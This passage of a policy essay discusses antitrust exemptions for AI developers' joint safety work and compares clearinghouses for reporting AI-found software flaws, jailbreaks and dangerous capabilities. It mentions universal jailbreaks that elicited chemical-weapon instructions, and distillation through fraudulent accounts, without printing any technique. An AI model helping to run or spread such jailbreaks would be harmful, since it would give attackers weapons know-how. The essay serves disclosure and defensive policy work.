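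In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a more detailed version in the House and Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with building biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. It would probably cover a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons, which the 2015 Act probably doesn't cover.

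The bill would protect two activities on different terms:

| | Exchanging information or assistance | Jointly delaying or limiting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to address a listed risk, in good faith | Only to address a listed risk, in good faith |
| Advance notice to the Justice Department | No | Yes, naming the risk and the scope of the delay |
| Government approval | No | No |
| Maximum length | None | None |
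| Explicit statement that price-fixing, market division and boycotts stay illegal | Yes | No |

A company relying on the exemption would have to prove it met the conditions. Recipients would need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for other purposes, so B could not give A's test results to its sales team. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the listed risks, even if it was well-intentioned.

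The missing statement in the second column may be a drafting oversight, since a delay also meant to raise prices would fail the purpose test. Congress should still add the statement. A sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), lists price-fixing and boycotts as illegal without distinguishing between the two activities. It also lists Google as a supporter of the bill.

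An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected exchanging information to coordinate delays. The July bill goes further by expressly protecting the agreement to delay. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

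Opponents think the largest developers would use an antitrust exemption to protect their position. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration used that term for a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

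A joint delay would be profitable only if customers had no other supplier. If three leading developers postponed their models by six months, a competitor outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. That risk makes a secret cartel less attractive, but it also gives the leaders a reason to seek regulation that slows everyone else. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore reasonable, although a developer that sincerely feared its own models would also want a rule that covered its competitors.

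The bill's purpose test would catch an obvious cartel. The carmakers could not have shown that their only aim was to protect public health, since they had agreed not to clean exhaust more thoroughly. An AI delay would be harder to judge because it could give engineers time to fix a real flaw while also saving each company millions in computing costs. A court would have to decide whether the saving was an "insubstantial" part of the purpose, and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

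Secrecy makes this worse because the bill would exempt notices to the Justice Department from public disclosure, so customers and smaller developers might be unable to challenge a delay they didn't know had been agreed. The department would know, but it would not have to respond, and the delay could start as soon as the companies sent their notice. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring approval within a few days, setting an expiry date, and publishing the companies' names and the length of the delay once any urgent flaw was fixed.

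The objection that exchanges between rivals could enable a cartel is much weaker for technical warnings. A shared attack pattern helps the recipient repair its filter without giving either developer any control over the market. A group of leading developers could still keep useful warnings from start-ups, as members of the Frontier Model Forum can now. An exemption from competition law could address this by requiring large developers to offer a filter or a basic warning to others at risk.

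### Is existing law enough?

FMF members exchange jailbreaks without an antitrust exemption for AI, so existing law evidently leaves room for some cooperation. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on shared safety assurances, though *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. Miller, a lawyer, also concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

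Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption from competition law, but many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating releases, which is the hardest case. If existing law can handle that, it should easily handle rivals warning each other about a jailbreak.

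The best evidence that legal uncertainty does harm concerns distillation. The FMF's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. The bill's sponsors cite an Anthropic finding that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of under 700 per account, which one developer alone could easily miss.

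The Just Security article uses this testimony to argue for the bill. It is not neutral, because its writers had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the bill's sponsors input. But it is right that federal guidance would not stop customers from suing or states from enforcing their own laws. The bill would not stop lawsuits either, because a company would have to prove its defence in court. It would make a good defence more likely to succeed, which should make lawyers more willing to approve an exchange.

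Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can also authorise developers to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. Supreme Court decisions require the state to set a clear policy and actively supervise what the companies do. So California could not simply declare that any agreement called a safety measure was lawful, and it would need officials able to judge whether a delay was justified. That supervision would answer part of the cartel objection, which the federal bill leaves largely to the Justice Department and the courts.

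Congress would do better to separate warnings from delays. For technical warnings, the agencies could issue a statement like the one from 2014 almost immediately, and a narrow exemption could later add protection from private lawsuits. A joint delay should need a public authority's approval, because the companies that benefit from it should not be the only ones deciding how long it lasts. Neither change would bind the European Commission, so a developer with European customers would still have to keep launch dates and costs out of its messages to rivals.

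## Sending reports through a clearinghouse

A developer whose model finds a flaw in 20 companies' products can write to all 20, or it can send one report to a clearinghouse, whose staff find the right people to tell. Outside researchers have even more reason to use one, because they often don't know whom to contact and have no lawyer to tell them what they may say to each company.

### What a clearinghouse does

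Coordinators of ordinary software flaws have done similar work for decades. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) outlines how analysts who support CISA deal with a report, and CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes intake at a long-established coordination centre in Pittsburgh. A clearinghouse for AI findings could combine these steps with a few others:

1. The finder submits a report through a secure form and gets a tracking number. Staff may ask questions before they accept the case.
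2. Staff check whether anyone has already reported the flaw and ask the product's maker to confirm it. If necessary, a laboratory tests what an attacker could do with it.
3. They rate its severity, so that an urgent report doesn't wait behind trivial ones.
4. They notify every affected party at once and propose a release date.
5. They hold the embargo. If the news leaks, they tell everyone whether the date has changed.
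6. After the release, they publish an advisory, credit the finder and add the case to public totals.

A clearinghouse with an up-to-date contact list could have helped PHP's maintainers in October 2026 by contacting the large cloud hosts for them and sending everyone the same instructions when the embargo broke.

### Many unfixed flaws in one place

The main danger is that attackers could steal the reports a clearinghouse collects. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, asked Cybersecurity Dive why anyone would hack a thousand separate projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

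The number of unfixed flaws an attacker could learn about by breaching a clearinghouse depends on how many reports arrive and how long each flaw stays unfixed. If a clearinghouse accepts 200 valid reports a week and developers take ten weeks on average to fix a flaw, its files will describe about 200 × 10 = 2,000 unfixed flaws at any time. If developers took three weeks, the number would fall to about 600.

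A shortage of staff would make a theft more damaging. If a clearinghouse receives 200 reports a week and its analysts can process only 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 1,300 after six months. The unprocessed reports would be the most valuable to a thief, because many of the affected developers would not yet know about the flaws.

The clearinghouse could also store less by keeping an index of products, severity ratings and release dates, while finders send working examples, encrypted, straight to the makers. Staff who need to test an example could use an isolated computer and delete the file within a week. The clearinghouse would then hold at most about 200 working examples instead of 2,000. The index would still need protection because, as the PHP case showed, the name of the software can be enough of a hint for an attacker.

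A clearinghouse run by a government could also leak reports. Moussouris notes that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

### Gold Eagle

The American clearinghouse began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. He had to consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to stop organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, find and confirm vulnerabilities, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

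The White House (2026) launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July and said that it was already receiving reports. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department take part, along with open-source groups and infrastructure companies that the administration did not name. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it will join. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

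The order sets no rules for protecting what the clearinghouse receives, even though its section 3, on early government access to unreleased models, calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements. Gold Eagle also opened while administrators were still building a system to pass vulnerabilities without leaks to the people who needed them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

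Accounts differ on who controls Gold Eagle day to day. The Record reported that the Treasury houses it with support from other agencies, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as managing it together. A company deciding whether to send a report therefore can't easily tell which agency's staff will open it.

The order also sets no deadline for telling a product's maker about a flaw. Schlangen (2026), in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, asks who decides when to tell the maker. This matters because Gold Eagle is supposed to look for flaws as well as receive reports of them. A flaw that the government discovers would normally go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials can vote to keep it secret. If a company's report prompts a government scan that finds a related flaw, the company has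 no public assurance that the maker will be told.

### What experts expected of it

A month after the launch, specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive most liked the idea of telling people which patches to install first. The government knows more than most companies about which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, and operators of industrial systems often don't know how a flaw affects them. This help is also urgent. In March, the security company Mandiant had reported that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before patches came out.

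They expected less from coordinated scanning. Moussouris pointed out that researchers outside the programme would go on scanning whatever they liked, so the realistic gain was stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's work. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought checking reports was no longer much of a problem, because organisations had learned to separate real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. That may be true of companies like his, but PHP's small security team was still sorting through invalid and duplicate reports in 2026 and would have benefited from someone else filtering them first.

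Several experts doubted that the Treasury should be in charge. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, wanted the administration to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this job. Moussouris said that the Treasury had neither the experience nor the relationships with researchers and software makers. The Treasury is also not a neutral recipient. It includes the regulator of national banks, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went to its secretary shortly before the shutdown. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

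Another objection is that companies already know about more flaws than they can fix. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes three executives who made this point. All three work for security companies, but they are probably right. One noted that CISA's catalogue of flaws under attack had over 1,600 entries and that federal agencies were missing the deadlines for fixing them. If Gold Eagle speeds up reporting without speeding up repairs, it will mainly lengthen its list of unfixed flaws.

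### Changes since the launch

Gold Eagle's reports originally arrived through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosted and CISA sponsored. On 17 September CISA moved its own disclosure work to a new system, VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that CISA promised better tools for secure communication but did not answer questions about security. According to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026), open cases would move within weeks, while inactive ones would stay on the old platform. This leaves two collections of records to protect. Neither article explains whether Gold Eagle's reports now go to CISA, the university or both.

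The agencies behind Gold Eagle have had other troubles. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the tracking of software flaws, was leaving CISA. In November, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took some systems offline after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). The incident has no known connection to Gold Eagle, but a company could reasonably ask whether Gold Eagle shares any systems with the bureau. *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (Federal News Network, 2026) also reports that the White House was reorganising its cyber staff after a change of leaders.

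The legal protection is also temporary. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 Act.

All of this makes it harder to persuade companies to volunteer reports. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, a former federal security chief says industry participation could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges. ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* cites three election technology companies that had already begun withholding sensitive information from CISA, in some cases because they feared that vulnerability data could leak or be used against them.

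### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated fixes between researchers and software companies since 1988, and it still does so after CISA's move. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 2026) described a flaw in how several companies' programs compare file names on Macs. The flaw could let an attacker overwrite protected files, and no single company could have fixed it for everyone.

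CERT/CC puts the affected companies in one shared case, where they can talk to each other directly. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* explains that this spreads information faster and reduces the need for a coordinator to relay messages. Researchers can take part under a display name of their choice, according to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*. If a company doesn't respond, CERT/CC tries to get it to take part. Its usual policy is to publish the flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the company never responds or no patch exists.

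These rules need changing for jailbreaks. A shared case would show each developer that its rivals have the same weakness, so the coordinator should talk to each developer separately. A fixed publication date also doesn't suit a jailbreak that has no complete fix. After 45 days, CERT/CC could disclose that such a jailbreak exists and how severe it is, but keep the technique private for longer.

The platform also has a security weakness, because someone who took over a coordinator's account might be able to read many cases. CERT/CC protects cases with accounts and access controls instead of encrypted email, which it considers error-prone at scale. This is convenient when dozens of companies need the same file.

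In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls it a concrete first step but notes that it depends on developers choosing to engage. The tool also doesn't supply the people needed to handle the jailbreaks that researchers report. Moussouris said CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts for Gold Eagle's reports alone. Judging whether a model's biology advice is dangerous also requires different specialists.

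### Secrecy terms in bug bounties

Developers already receive reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

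A participant who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI may then discover that it also works on a Google model. Warning Google or CAISI might break the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in one place that such agreements indefinitely prevent disclosure to governments and other developers, and in another that it is legally ambiguous whether participants may tell other developers. The second description fits the quoted terms better, especially as Anthropic can give permission. But a researcher who must ask permission or risk a lawsuit may well say nothing.

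The developers' strongest reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a jailbreak before engineers block it. Some details should stay private even after that, such as weapon-making instructions and anything that would help attackers get around the fix. These arguments justify hiding the prompts and the model's answers, but not stopping a researcher from telling CAISI or an affected rival that the jailbreak exists, or from later telling the public how long the fix took.

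Anthropic accepts looser terms for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Researchers can report them without a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected developers and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government shut the model down. That probably played a part, but there is also a safety reason, which is that a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while no comparable fix exists for a recipe for nerve gas.

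Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google's stated reason is that fixing problems with a model's content takes long-term work across several disciplines. Repairs may therefore be slow, but that doesn't explain why researchers should have no proper way to report the problem. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone suing them prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this is why xAI didn't respond further, and it's also possible that nobody read the email.

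Both authors have a stake in better reporting channels. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. However, their case rests largely on the wording of the agreements rather than on their opinions.

### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

As a first step, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow these agreements. Researchers would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but could warn governments and affected developers. They could also describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Developers would publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks and let an independent expert hear appeals.

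Later, an independent organisation would take over. It would check who its researchers are, accept their reports year-round and grade them with help from outside specialists. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then help the researcher publish once the embargo ended.

The organisation would also host jailbreak datasets for training filters, which conflicts with the aim of storing as little as possible. They would stay useful to thieves long after developers had fixed their own models, because other models might still have the same weaknesses. It would be safer for the organisation to arrange transfers between developers without keeping copies.

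Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Raw counts could mislead. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models just by combining simple public techniques. If a researcher submitted 100 variants that a single filter could block, counting each one would make the model look far worse than one that nobody had tested. The organisation should count such a group once and publish how much testing each model received.

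Developers would pay for the bounties under this plan, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify who would pay the staff. A developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to withdraw its money. Fixing contributions several years in advance would weaken that threat.

Some critics oppose any central body. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that a state-run clearinghouse encourages groupthink and regulatory capture, and lets the state see proprietary algorithms and model weights. It argues instead for decentralised disclosure led by industry, with Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example. The worry about weights is exaggerated for most reports, since companies can report a jailbreak or a software flaw without sharing weights. Decentralised disclosure also works only if companies respond to reports, and Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI suggests that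 some don't.

### Warnings about dangerous capabilities

A clearinghouse for flaws is poorly suited to reports about a model that works as intended but could help someone build a weapon. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a separate system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which are capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. Developers and outside testers who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator, under voluntary or compulsory rules. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to analyse and respond to the danger.

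For example, a tester might find that a model can help a novice order dangerous DNA without alerting the supplier. The developer could restrict its model, but a competitor's model might have the same ability within months. A warning would give DNA suppliers those months to improve their checks. The suppliers would need to know which check was failing, but not how the developer trained the model or which prompts the tester used.

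The coordinator would therefore need less dangerous material than a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. But its reports could lead to harsher consequences, because when there is no flaw to fix, officials may restrict the model. CAISI would be a natural coordinator because it already tests models for dangerous capabilities. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5, so developers would want a rule limiting how the department could use their warnings.

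### How the designs compare

Some entries in this table are judgements about how a design would probably work, since two of the four don't yet exist.

| | Gold Eagle | CERT/CC with FLARE-AI | Independent jailbreak body | Dual-use coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from spies and enforcers | Weak: the Treasury leads and the NSA advises | Better, though it relies on federal money | Strong, if developers can't control it | Depends on the agency chosen |
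| Minimal storage | No published rules | Keeps case files on a shared platform | Would host jailbreak datasets | Can often work without prompts |
| Funding | Existing agency budgets | Too few analysts for a large programme | Developers pay bounties; staff costs unsettled | Would probably need public money |
| Liability | Relies on the 2015 Act | Same Act for software flaws, less certain for jailbreaks | Needs contracts with developers | Probably outside the Act |
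| Foreign and open-weight developers | May distrust a body the NSA advises | Can contact them, but they may not reply | Covers those that agree to join | Can warn defenders without their help |
| Public accountability | No stated measures of success | Publishes advisories | Would publish figures for each model | Would need public summaries |

Repairs don't reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the clearinghouse should also warn the companies that host these models, since they can add their own filters. If the developer is Chinese, the clearinghouse should assume that the report may reach the Chinese government within 48 hours.

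Researchers face legal risks that none of these designs removes. Testing a jailbreak can break a developer's terms of use, and Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it examined. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Honest researchers are not the target, but one who tests a live system without permission could have trouble proving good intent. A clearinghouse can't grant immunity from prosecution, but it can require participating developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow its rules.

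Gold Eagle could most easily improve its public accountability. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". It would be useful to measure how long it typically takes to notify the maker after a report, how long a fix typically takes after that, and how many flaws are still open after 90 days. The total number of reports received would be a poor measure, since 5,000 reports might include 4,000 duplicates. An inspector could separately check who had opened the files, including anyone from the NSA.

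### Which route suits which finding

A flaw in a single company's product should normally be reported directly to that company. Involving a clearinghouse creates another copy of the report, so it is worth doing only if the company doesn't answer.

For a software flaw that affects many companies, CERT/CC is the best choice because it has the contacts and decades of practice. Gold Eagle becomes more useful once a fix exists, when banks and power companies need to know which patches to install first. Lorenc expected people to turn to it when "something needs national coordination". A developer could send Gold Eagle the fix, the severity rating and the list of affected products, but withhold the working example.

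Jailbreaks that work on several developers' models are the strongest reason to set up an independent clearinghouse, especially when an outside researcher finds them, because outsiders can't use the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. Until one exists, researchers without contacts can use FLARE-AI, but they should leave out the prompts and harmful answers until a developer has replied and agreed on a secure way to send them. Anyone joining a bounty programme should first ask for written permission to warn CAISI and other affected developers.

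Reports of dangerous capabilities should go to a coordinator such as CAISI, which can warn defenders in the relevant field. Sending them to Gold Eagle would make sense only if they concern hacking skills, and only to help operators strengthen their systems.

Anyone who finds a weakness in widely used encryption should first report it directly to the defenders and library maintainers who will organise the replacement, rather than to a general clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would have to hold the report far longer than most before the flaw was fixed, and few of its staff could assess it. It can help later by telling thousands of organisations what to replace and how soon, without ever holding the details of the attack.
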